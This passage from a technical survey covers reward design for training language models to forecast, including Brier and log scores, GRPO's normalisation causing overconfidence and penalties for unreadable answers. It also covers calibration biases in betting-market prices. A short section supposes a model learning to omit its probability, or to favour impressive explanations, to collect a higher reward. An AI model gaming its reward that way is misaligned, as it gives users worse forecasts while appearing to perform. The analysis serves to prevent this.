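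The log and Brier rewards differed more in the other two columns. Training on the log score mainly made forecasts more consistent, while training on the Brier score made them more informative but left most of the noise. Noise matters less to a user who can combine several forecasts. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610, and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. The Brier-trained model's median forecasts also had a slightly better log score. A user who acts on single forecasts has more reason to prefer the log-trained model.

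The first comparison used one run per reward, so the team repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. This time the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier-trained runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about four times as wide as the gap between the averages. Both rewards produced an average ranking score of 0.7395. The experiment therefore gives no reason to choose one reward over the other on accuracy or ranking.

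Two differences persisted. Every log-trained run had a better log score than every Brier-trained run, which would happen by luck one time in 20 if the rewards were equivalent. The log-trained runs again had less noise but also less information than the Brier-trained runs, and the statistical model's probability for each of these two differences was above 99.9%. Average calibration error was also lower with the log reward, at 0.043 against 0.066, although one of the three log-trained runs did no better than a typical Brier-trained one.

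These results come from one model and one set of news questions. All five rewards used the same settings, including the learning rate, and tuning them for each reward might change the ranking. Output length varied sevenfold, so the runs used unequal amounts of computation. The log-trained model matched the Brier-trained one while writing less than half as much. It would therefore need less computation to run if the difference is repeatable, but the team reported lengths for only one run of each.

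The experiment is also too small to test the log score's main theoretical advantage. By the same two-standard-error test as in the die example, showing that a forecast of 2% beats one of 0.1% takes about 420 events with a true chance of 2% under the log score, and about 870 under the Brier score. The 965 test questions are unlikely to include that many such events. Telling 50% from 40% takes about 400 questions under either score.

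### Results from other training runs

Other teams trained on only one of the two scores, or compared them only briefly. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used the Brier score to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The training set had 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the larger runs added 100,000 that a language model wrote from sources such as news articles. Training used each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led the 14-billion-parameter model to memorize outcomes.

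On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215. The best trained system, which combined seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190, and its calibration error was 0.062, down from 0.089. It beat OpenAI's much larger o1, which scored 0.202, but the market price at the time of the forecast scored 0.151. The system closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Some of that gain may have come from combining forecasts, since a version trained on the 10,000 market questions alone scored 0.199.

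In one run of that project, the model often gave forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. For a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, its output described the chance as "astronomically low" and gave a forecast of 0.000. The main cause was probably a scaling step in the training algorithm, since far fewer forecasts were extreme after the team removed it. But the Brier score does little to discourage such forecasts. When the true chance is 1%, forecasting 0% instead of 1% worsens the score by only 0.0001 on average.

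Turtel and colleagues used the log score as the reward to train the Qwen3-32B model whose Metaculus results appeared earlier. The model made four attempts per question, and its forecasts were clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999. Before training, it was slightly better than a constant forecast of 50% by the Brier score but worse by the log score (−0.721 against −0.693), which penalizes confident mistakes more. Training raised the log score to −0.574. On 500 further questions, written by the same automated process as the training set, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 and the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.060. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model did not improve the scores by a comparable amount.

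Mantic did the reverse, training gpt-oss-120b on the Brier score and testing it on a rescaled log score. The trained model scored 45.8, about twice the 22.3 from always answering 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes among similar questions in the previous tournament. Each of these two runs therefore improved the score it hadn't used as a reward, as one would expect if the models had learned to estimate probabilities better.

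In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Mantic also reports that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, but gives no figures. Mantic suggests this is because the Brier score stays between 0 and 1, so the updates to the model vary less. For example, suppose two attempts at a question forecast 2% and 0.1%. If the event happens, their rewards differ by 3.0 under the log score and by 0.04 under the Brier score. If it doesn't, they differ by 0.02 under the log score and by 0.0004 under the Brier score. Under the log score, a rare surprise can therefore dominate the update from a batch of questions, since most of them have much smaller differences in reward.

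The log reward can be stable. It worked well on the same model in the five-score experiment, where clipping limited the largest penalties. *AlphaBet* also compares the two scores, training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, once on each. On 3,188 test forecasts, many of them on questions with several possible outcomes, the Brier-trained model did slightly better on both measures. Its Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.673, against 0.687 for the log-trained model, and its log score was −1.515, against −1.542. The gaps are small, and the log reward in this comparison was the one with the improper cap.

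For most yes/no questions, the Brier score is the simpler choice, because it needs no clipping and no experiment has shown a clear loss of accuracy from using it. The log score makes more sense when users will act on probabilities of a few per cent or less. The designer should then clip the forecasts rather than cap the reward, and include enough rare events in the training and test sets to reveal any difference between the two scores.

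## Keeping the training algorithm from distorting the reward

Under a proper score, the honest forecast has the highest expected reward. But GRPO first converts each attempt's reward into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages that attempt. In GRPO's original form, this conversion can favour an overconfident forecast even when the reward is the Brier or log score.

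The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards (a measure of how widely they vary), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the Real Madrid example, the mean reward is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the four attempts have advantages of 1.11, 0.58, −0.14 and −1.55.

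### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

Subtracting the mean reward doesn't change the direction of the average update. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so raising every reward by the same amount can't make every answer more likely, and it has no effect on the average update. The mean includes each attempt's own reward, which multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G in a group of G attempts. With four attempts, the average update is a quarter smaller.

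Dividing by the standard deviation σ is different, because σ depends on whether the event happened. Suppose the true chance is 0.2 and a model forecasts 0.18 in one attempt and 0.22 in another. The two forecasts are equally good on average, so training should favour neither.

| | If the event happens (20%) | If it does not (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for 0.18 | −0.6724 | −0.0324 | −0.1604 |
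| Brier reward for 0.22 | −0.6084 | −0.0484 | −0.1604 |
| Advantage of 0.22 after subtracting the mean | 0.032 | −0.008 | 0 |
| Advantage of 0.22 after also dividing | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |

The higher forecast earns the larger reward only a quarter as often as the lower one, but by a margin four times as large. Division removes that compensation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The lower forecast earns the larger reward 80% of the time, so training pushes a correct model's forecast down. The average push is −0.6, or 2q − 1, the same expression as for the pull of the binary accuracy reward.

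Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out the effect for larger groups. Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation of a group's rewards when the event happens, and σ₀ the same when it doesn't. Division in effect replaces the weights q and 1 − q in the expected reward with q/σ₁ and (1 − q)/σ₀. If the forecasts lie close together around p, then under the Brier score σ₁ is proportional to 1 − p and σ₀ to p. Rescaling the two weights so that they sum to one gives the probability that training now treats as correct:

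qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

The log score leads to the same formula, so switching between the two scores doesn't help.

In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the odds of the true chance by the odds of the current forecast. A model that correctly forecasts 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, so its new target has odds of 1 to 16, or about 0.06. Once it reaches that target, the next one is 1 to 64, or about 0.015, and so on towards 0. For events with a chance above one half, the forecasts go towards 1. Training can also increase an existing error. If the true chance is 0.4 and the model forecasts 0.3, the target is 0.22.

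This formula is an approximation for large groups with closely spaced forecasts. When forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the distortion disappears. Bereket and Leskovec simulated groups of 1,000 forecasts for an event with a 70% chance. The advantages were nearly correct for evenly spread forecasts. When the forecasts clustered around 0.7, overconfident ones received advantages that were too high, and the error grew as the forecasts became more extreme. A model can therefore improve early in training and get worse once its forecasts are roughly right.

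The effect of division is harder to predict in small groups. In a task that rewarded varied answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group* found that division made training settle up to 0.19 away from where it otherwise would, and that this shift did not change steadily with group size. The figure of 0.06 therefore shows the direction of the shift, but a real run with four or eight attempts may have a different target.

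### Overconfidence in actual training runs

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own true chance of "yes". Their toy model chose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category and received the log score. With division, it ended up forecasting 1% for every category whose true chance was below one half and 99% for every category whose true chance was above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 without division. Accuracy was 75% either way, because the forecasts stayed on the correct side of one half.

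They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on laboratory results to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. On genes outside the training set, the calibration error was 0.292 when GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't, while accuracy was 67% and 68%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm from dividing, because they chose the other models' stopping point by validation reward and evaluated standard GRPO at the same step, long after its own validation reward had begun to fall. Two other algorithms without this division also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

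This division is also the scaling step that probably caused the extreme forecasts in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With it, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, compared with 7.9% without it. Some extreme forecasts are justified, so these shares alone can't show which model was better calibrated.

*AlphaBet* gives a more direct test and a proof for questions with any number of outcomes. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the weight on each outcome k by 1/(σₖ + ε), where σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when k occurs. The target stays correct only if all the σₖ are equal.

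With three or more outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious. Suppose the true chances in a football match are 45% for a home win, 35% for an away win and 20% for a draw. Two attempts both give the draw 20%, but one gives the home side 47% and the other 43%. Their average Brier scores are equal. The 47% attempt scores better only if the home side wins, which happens 45% of the time. The 43% attempt scores better after an away win or a draw, so division pushes the favourite's probability down.

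The *AlphaBet* runs with division became overconfident. The table compares them with the earlier Brier and log runs, which did not use division. Lower scores are better, and the untrained model scored 0.731.

| Training reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Both runs with division therefore ended up worse than the untrained model. In the Brier pair, about half of the gap comes from unusable answers (121 with division, 3 without), but the gap remained statistically significant when the team compared only forecasts that were usable in both runs. Division mostly hurt calibration and did less harm to the model's ability to separate likely from unlikely outcomes. Neither pair showed a significant difference in how often the top-rated outcome occurred (p = 0.099 and 0.114), so a developer who tracked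 only accuracy could miss the problem.

### Why GRPO divides, and what removing it costs

The division is useful in mathematics training, where rewards are often nearly all 0 or all 1. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, explains that the division preserves a useful signal by emphasizing the differences between attempts. Forecasting needs the division less. Mantic points out in a guest post for Thinking Machines that different probabilities always earn different Brier rewards, so ties are rare and groups of eight are enough.

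Division also gives too much weight to trivial disagreements. Two forecasts of 0.70 and 0.71 produce as strong an update as two of 0.20 and 0.80. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that dividing hurts when rewards are noisy and close together. In its experiments on open-ended writing, removing the division improved quality and variety.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced the usual replacement, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the standard deviation because it gives questions unequal weight in training. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by each answer's length, because dividing by length weakens the per-token penalty for long, bad answers and so can encourage longer ones. Mantic, Turtel et al., Chandak et al. and the five-score experiment all trained without dividing by the standard deviation.

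Removing the division can make training less stable, because unusually large rewards keep their full size. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, the model trained without division sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or wrote nonsensical fragments. The team added penalties for such text when it scaled up to the larger training set. The penalties made both nonsense and extreme forecasts less common, though some broken sentences remained.

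### Scoring several forecasts of one event

*AlphaBet* also trains on each event more than once. Its agent forecasts the event on several dates, searching only news published by each date, and receives a separate score for each forecast. An event might have a 30% chance a month before the deadline and an 80% chance in the final week. The eventual outcome can score both forecasts, because each expected score is highest at the probability justified on that date. GRPO compares attempts only with others made on the same date, so an early forecast isn't compared with a later, easier one.

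The training set had 3,965 combinations of event and date, drawn from 1,028 Polymarket events. For comparison, the team trained another model on one date per event, spread evenly across early, middle and late dates. The team tested both models on Forecast-Dojo, which uses later Polymarket events, and on FutureX, a separate set of forecasting questions.

| Training | Forecast-Dojo Brier | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | FutureX Brier | FutureX accuracy |
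|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| One date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| Several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Several dates with a notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 | 55.2% |

On Forecast-Dojo, using several dates helped early forecasts most. The benefit was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the close and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. On FutureX, the overall Brier gain of 0.012 is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. Part of the benefit may come from seeing more varied prompts. Both runs had the same number of attempts per training step, so the single-date model saw each prompt nearly four times as often. The extra dates also add no new outcomes, since all forecasts of an event share one result.

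The notebook, which carries the agent's notes from one date to the next, didn't help. This may be because each date's score affects only what the agent wrote on that date, so the agent isn't rewarded for notes that improve later forecasts.

To find out where the gains came from, the team gave the same articles to the trained and untrained models. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Replacing the untrained agent's articles with the trained agent's improved a model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities, although the agent also became somewhat better at searching.

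### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

Many training programs subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting one. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. It can keep a model from drifting into nonsense, but it also changes which forecast is best. With a fixed reference, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's expected reward.

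For example, suppose an event has a 20% chance, and the starting model's forecasts centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Under the Brier reward, the best policy's forecasts centre on about 26% with β = 0.005 and about 21% with β = 0.001. The penalty therefore preserves some of the starting model's bias.

Removing GRPO's division also gives the penalty more influence at the same β. In the Real Madrid group, dividing by 0.11 made the differences in reward nine times larger, so without the division the penalty is nine times as large relative to those differences.

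*AlphaBet* and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* use no such penalty. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* starts with β = 0.005 but regularly resets the reference to the current model, which slows training without tying the model to its starting point. A small penalty does not always do visible harm. Bereket and Leskovec used β = 0.001 in the gene experiment, and the models trained without division were still well calibrated.

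### Rewards for format and penalties for missing forecasts

The format reward in *AlphaBet* subtracts up to 1 for a badly formatted answer and up to 0.5 for calls to tools that don't exist, so an agent that follows the rules loses nothing. The scorer in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* can also add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. The bonus is riskier because a model could get a higher reward for a slightly worse forecast with a more impressive explanation.

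*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* gives an unreadable answer a Brier penalty of −1 in training and −0.25 in evaluation. If training used the milder penalty, the model could learn to leave out its probability as a shortcut.

A well-calibrated model has no reason to take this shortcut, because an honest forecast's expected reward, −q(1 − q), is never below −0.25. An inaccurate forecast loses a further (p − q)², which takes it below −0.25 whenever

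|p − q| > |0.5 − q|,

which means that the forecast is further from the true chance than 50% is. If the true chance is 40% and the model says 25%, its expected reward is −0.2625, and giving no number would be better. Answering 50% would earn the same as giving no number, so the reward provides no reason to prefer the usable answer. The temptation is greatest early in training. Turtel and colleagues' untrained model barely beat a constant 50%, so leaving out the number would probably have paid on the kinds of question it found hardest.

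With a penalty of −1, any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 beats a missing one, whatever the outcome. But one unreadable answer can hide the differences between the others. If the fourth Real Madrid attempt had been unreadable and earned 0 on the recipe's scale from 0 to 1, the group's mean would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.65, and the forecast of 0.45 would have scored well above the mean instead of just below it. The standard deviation would also have risen from 0.11 to 0.38, so dividing by it would have shrunk the gaps between the three valid forecasts' advantages to less than a third of their former size.

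This problem fades once the model has learned the format. In the football recipe from Thinking Machines, the two models gave valid answers 99.8% and 98.6% of the time before training, and almost always after 16 steps. Most projects penalize unreadable answers harshly, including *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains agents on new questions every day. The table compares the reward for an unreadable answer with the lowest reward a valid forecast can earn.

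| Project | Reward | Worst valid forecast | Unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FutureWorld* | Brier | −1 | −1 |
| Football recipe | 1 minus Brier loss | 0 | 0 |
| *AlphaBet* | Brier, several outcomes | −2 | −2, plus format penalties |
| Bereket and Leskovec | Log | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | Log | −6.9 | −8 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | Spherical | about 0 | 0 |

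The right reward for an unreadable answer depends on the scale. Zero is the lowest possible reward in the football recipe, but under the negative Brier score it is the reward for a perfect forecast. A designer who switched from the football recipe to the negative Brier score and kept zero for unreadable answers would give them the highest possible reward on every question.

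## How far betting-market prices can be trusted

The Brier and log scores need only a forecast and an outcome. Rewards for profit or for beating the closing price also need a market price, so any error in the price carries over into the reward. Market prices are good forecasts overall, and few language models have beaten them. Errors in market prices are typically small, often less than two percentage points. But some are predictable, and at long odds a predictable error of one point can give a bettor an expected profit of half the stake.

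### Turning odds into probabilities

Decimal odds are the total payout, including the stake, on a winning bet of 1. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.50 on one tennis player and 2.70 on the other. A bet on the first breaks even on average if that player wins with probability 1/1.50 = 0.667, and a bet on the second breaks even at 1/2.70 = 0.370. These sum to 1.037, while the players' actual chances of winning must sum to 1. The extra 0.037 is the bookmaker's margin.

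The simplest way to remove the margin is to divide each figure by the sum of the two. Another way is to subtract the same amount from each. A third is to raise both to the same power, chosen so that they sum to 1. The table shows the results of all three methods for the tennis match and for a more one-sided match with odds of 1.05 and 13.00.

| Method | Odds 1.50 | Odds 2.70 | Odds 1.05 | Odds 13.00 |
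|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | 0.667 | 0.370 | 0.952 | 0.077 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.643 | 0.357 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| Subtract equally | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.938 | 0.062 |
| Raise to a power | 0.651 | 0.349 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The methods differ by less than one percentage point in the first match, but in the second their estimates of the outsider's chance range from 5.4% to 7.5%. A model that forecasts 6.5% is therefore below the market under one method and above it under another.

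A contract can have more than one price even on an exchange, where there is no bookmaker. On Kalshi, a US exchange, traders can buy either "Yes" or "No" on an event. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a contract on whether monthly US inflation in April 2025 would exceed 0.3%. Six days before the figure came out, a Yes cost 32 cents and a No cost 72 cents, so buying both cost $1.04 for a guaranteed payout of $1. A No price of 72 cents means that someone was offering 28 cents for a Yes, and the last trade was also at 28 cents. A designer could reasonably record the market's probability as 28%, 32% or the midpoint, 30%.

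### Longshots at the racetrack

Dividing by the sum is correct only if every price is too high by the same proportion. Racetracks are a good place to check this, because they produce many results and often use the parimutuel system. The track pools all the bets on a race, takes a cut and shares the rest among the winners, so the bets set the odds. If bettors judged the horses correctly and cared only about money, a bet on any horse would lose the same percentage on average.

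Bettors lose far more on longshots than on favourites. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used official data on 6.4 million starts in US horse races from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%, random bets lost 23%, and bets on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. This is the favourite–longshot bias, in which prices overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes and understate those of likely ones. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) reports average losses of 15% at even money and 37% at 30/1.

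These losses show how much to correct each price. A horse at even money has a raw probability of 50%, and a 15% loss means that such horses win 42.5% of the time. At 30/1, the raw probability is 3.2% and the true frequency is about 2.0%. The right correction therefore multiplies the raw probability by 0.85 at even money and by 0.63 at 30/1. Dividing the raw probabilities by their sum multiplies both by the same number, which leaves the longshot's chance too high. Raising them to a power is usually more accurate where the bias exists, because it shrinks small probabilities by a larger proportion.

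Snowberg and Wolfers found the same pattern in Australia and Britain, and in US studies going back to 1949. But earlier researchers found no bias in 5,343 races in Hong Kong or 1,738 in Japan. *Bookmaker and pari-mutuel Betting* notes that the bias tends to be stronger with bookmakers than in parimutuel pools, which sometimes show no bias or the reverse bias. It attributes part of the difference to the grid of odds each kind of market uses. A 1988 survey by Thaler and Ziemba suggested that bets on extreme favourites make money, but Snowberg and Wolfers, using larger samples, found no such profit in any of their datasets.

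### Why bettors overpay for longshots

Economists have two main kinds of explanation. In the first, bettors know the true chances but enjoy risk. If U(O) is the value they place on winning at odds of O to 1, they are indifferent between two horses when the chance of winning times U(O) is the same for both. If U rises faster than the money won, they will accept a worse average return on a longshot.

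In the second, bettors care only about money but misjudge small chances. They treat a true probability x as π(x), and Snowberg and Wolfers found that a simple curve fits the data closely:

ln π(x) = −(−ln x)^0.928.

Under this formula, bettors treat a 1% chance as about 1.6% and a 90% chance as about 88%. The favourite's error is larger in percentage points, but the favourite is underpriced by only about 2%, while the longshot is overpriced by over 60%.

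Returns on single-horse bets can't show whether bettors misjudge horses' chances or have a taste for risk, because either explanation can fit any pattern of returns. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore used combined bets such as the exacta, which names the horses that will come first and second. Single-horse bets lost about 18% on average at all odds between 4/1 and 9/1. If misjudgement is the cause, bettors judge these horses about equally well, so an exacta with a 4/1 horse first and a 9/1 horse second should return about as much as the reverse order. If a taste for risk is the cause, the reverse order should return less because it is riskier. The misjudgement explanation predicted the actual prices of combined bets more accurately.

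Other explanations address where the misjudgement comes from. Snowberg and Wolfers cite work by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which it arises because bettors start with different information. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* points out that a parimutuel pool has no bookmaker who could introduce a bias, so it is a good place to test such theories. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) disputes that the organizer is neutral. In its model, the organizer can gain by misleading customers about the odds, and if the cost of deception rises steeply enough, the best deception is to overstate longshots' chances and understate favourites' chances.

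### The bias on Kalshi and Polymarket

Longshots are overpriced on Kalshi, even though anyone can bet against them on an exchange. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from the exchange's start in 2021 to April 2025, using prices from up to ten days before closing. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average, while those above 50 cents made a small profit. The Iowa Electronic Markets, an early academic exchange, showed no such bias.

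They also fitted a straight line to the results. For a Yes contract costing P cents, the average profit before fees was

−1.736 + 0.034P cents.

Buyers at 5 cents lose an average of 1.6 cents per contract, which means that the event happens about 3.4% of the time. Buyers at 95 cents gain an average of 1.5 cents. A forecaster who repeats the 5-cent price has an expected Brier score only about 0.00025 worse than one who reports 3.4%, whereas a buyer at that price loses nearly a third of the stake on average.

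The average contract returned −20% before fees, even though every dollar one trader lost went to another. The average gives cheap and expensive contracts equal weight. If a 5-cent Yes contract has a 3% chance of paying out, its buyers lose 40% on average and buyers of the 95-cent No contract gain 2%, so the average return of the two contracts is −19%.

Returns also depended on whether a trader made or accepted the offer. Makers, who post an offer and wait, lost 9.6% on average, and takers, who accept one, lost 31.5% including fees. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce this pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances. In the model, the traders with the most extreme views accept worse prices because they don't want to risk missing the trade.

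*The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* (jonbecker) reports a milder bias across 72.1 million Kalshi trades. Contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, so buyers lost 16% on average. It attributes takers' losses to a preference for Yes contracts, and reports an expected loss of 41% on a Yes contract bought at 1 cent.

The regressions by Bürgi and colleagues suggest that Yes contracts are overpriced mainly when an event has several mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the winner of an Oscar. For these events, the fitted line shows a loss on Yes at every price. That happens when the Yes prices for all the outcomes add up to more than $1, so a designer may need to remove a margin even where there is no bookmaker. For events with a single yes/no question, the fitted loss turns into a gain at about 13 cents, although that estimate is imprecise.

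On Polymarket, the size of the bias depends on how one averages returns. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Polymarket groups related questions into events, such as an election with a separate question for each candidate. The table shows returns before fees for contracts held until they resolved.

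| What counts equally | Below 10 cents | 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each question | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.39% |

Longshots did worse in events with many questions and in the events that attracted the most longshot money. A designer who trains on one question per event may therefore face a different bias than one who trains on every question. The dollar-weighted loss is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −47% to +8%.

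Longshots can look overpriced or underpriced depending on how the error is measured. On Polymarket, counting each question equally, they lost money but paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. To see how both can happen, suppose one contract costs 1 cent and has a true chance of 0.5%, and another costs 9 cents and has a true chance of 10%. The average price is 0.25 points too low, but the returns are −50% and +11%, for an average of −19%. The cheapest contracts would dominate a reward measured in percentage returns.

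A price can differ from traders' average belief. In a model by the economist Manski, which Bürgi and colleagues describe, traders put all their money on the contract they prefer. A price of 60 cents is then compatible with an average belief anywhere from 36% to 84%. In other models, the price is much closer to the average belief if traders limit their stakes in a particular way and their beliefs are spread symmetrically.

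### Differences by topic, time and volume

Sports is the main exception on Polymarket, as these results from Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe show.

| Topic | Longshots, per question | Longshots, per dollar | Favourites, per question | Favourites, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.64% | +0.54% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.04% | +1.42% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | +0.09% | +1.83% |
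| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.50% | +0.03% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.23% | +0.14% |

Crypto and politics show the usual favourite-longshot bias under both averages. In sports, neither longshot figure is distinguishable from zero, and favourites lost slightly when each question counts equally. A correction that lowers longshot prices would therefore help on political questions but could hurt on sports questions.

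*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers both exchanges, also found that political prices are often too close to 50%. Bürgi and colleagues, however, found that the link between price and profit was weaker in politics than in most other topics and was not statistically significant. The findings may differ because Bürgi and colleagues' data cover only the last ten days before a market closes, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that calibration changes with the time left.

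One reason markets overprice unlikely outcomes is that traders must lock up money until an event resolves. Suppose an outcome a year away has a 98% chance and traders want a 5% return. They will pay about 93 cents for it, which prices the opposite outcome at about 7 cents when its true chance is 2%. Bürgi and colleagues cite a study of the Intrade exchange that found this kind of bias well before markets closed but no significant error near closing.

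Live sports prices also become less reliable late in a match. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of games and found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but much less so near expiry. On the British exchange Betfair, Whelan found that bets on longshots lost heavily as matches went on. An Intrade study found that prices for losing teams were too high in the last 15 minutes. Using prices from before the match starts avoids this problem, but using the last trade before the market closes may not.

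Moshrefi also found that parlays, which pay only if several bets all win, cost more than the product of the individual prices, and that the gap grew with the number of bets. This happened even when the individual prices were nearly perfectly calibrated. A designer who wants the probability that several events all happen can't simply take it from the parlay's price.

More trading does not remove the bias. Bürgi and colleagues divided Kalshi contracts into five groups by volume and found the bias in all of them, with a slope of 0.045 in the least traded group and 0.032 in the most traded. Large trades were no more accurate than small ones. The bias seems to be shrinking over time, since the slope fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025.

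Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that a fee on winnings can also move the price away from the true probability, even in a market that would otherwise be exactly right, while a trading fee that charges both sides equally does not. A designer therefore needs to check how each exchange charges before applying a correction from one to another.

### Opening and closing prices

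Prices generally become more accurate as an event approaches, because traders respond to news as it arrives. Bürgi and colleagues found that on Kalshi the average gap between price and outcome shrank each day over a market's last ten days and fell steeply on the final one. The improvement is less clear in sports betting, where opening and closing prices are a few hours or days apart.

Moskowitz (2021), in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, tested whether price moves before a game later reverse. The working-paper version of the study covers 59,592 games in the four main US leagues, for basketball, American football, baseball and hockey, with some data going back to 1985. For each bet, Moskowitz calculated the return from the opening price to the closing price and the return from the closing price to the final result. The test is whether the first predicts the second:

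return after the close = α + β × return from open to close.

If the closing price reflects all the news and no noise, β is 0. If the move was pure noise, the result reverses the whole move on average, and β is −1. A positive β means the price didn't move far enough.

The estimates were around −0.5 for basketball and American football, and similar for the other two sports. If a team's probability opens at 50% and closes at 56%, these estimates imply that its true chance is about 53%, so the price moved in the right direction but twice as far as it should have. They also imply that the opening and closing prices are about equally far from the truth, and that their midpoint is more accurate than either. The study includes bets on point spreads and total scores as well as simple wins.

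Errors in the recorded closing price could produce part of this result. A closing price that is too high by accident makes the first return too high and the second too low, so β becomes negative even if bettors react correctly. Moskowitz also considered whether bookmakers move prices sharply to protect themselves from well-informed customers. If they did, the reversals should be larger for the most heavily bet games, but they weren't.

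Some of the reversals occurred because bettors chased recent results. Prices moved towards teams that had done well in their last few games, and that part of the move fully reversed once the games were played. The effect was stronger early in the season, when people know less about how good the teams are. A forecaster trained to predict closing prices could therefore learn to anticipate bettors' overreaction as well as news.

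The overreaction was too small to profit from. In basketball, betting at the close against teams in good form returned about 0.5% a year before costs. Adding signals for teams that looked cheap and for the size of their market raised this to 2.6%, still far below the bookmaker's commission of around 10%.

Many prices never move. Levitt (2002) reports in *How Do Markets Function?* that bookmakers changed the price on an American football game only 1.4 times on average in the five days before it, usually by the smallest possible step. Moskowitz's data also come from bookmakers and include nothing after 2013, so the reversal rate of one half may not hold on exchanges or in today's betting markets.

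### Prices that bookmakers set on purpose

Levitt tested the common assumption that bookmakers set prices to attract equal money on both sides, so that the losers pay the winners and the bookmaker keeps the commission. He used 19,770 picks by 285 people in an online contest during the 2001–02 National Football League (NFL) season. They picked against the spread, so a pick of the favourite was correct only if that team won by more than a stated number of points. The spread brings each side's chance close to 50%. In ordinary betting, a customer risks $110 to win $100, and so must win 52.4% of bets to break even.

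In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one side, and favourites attracted 60.6% of picks overall. Favourites playing away were the most popular, with 68.2% of the picks in their games, but those picks won only 47.8% of the time. Levitt concludes that bookmakers know which teams their customers like and make those teams slightly too expensive.

If f is the share of money on the favourite, q its chance of beating the spread and v the commission rate, the bookmaker's expected profit per unit bet is

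(2 + v)(f + q − 2qf) − 1.

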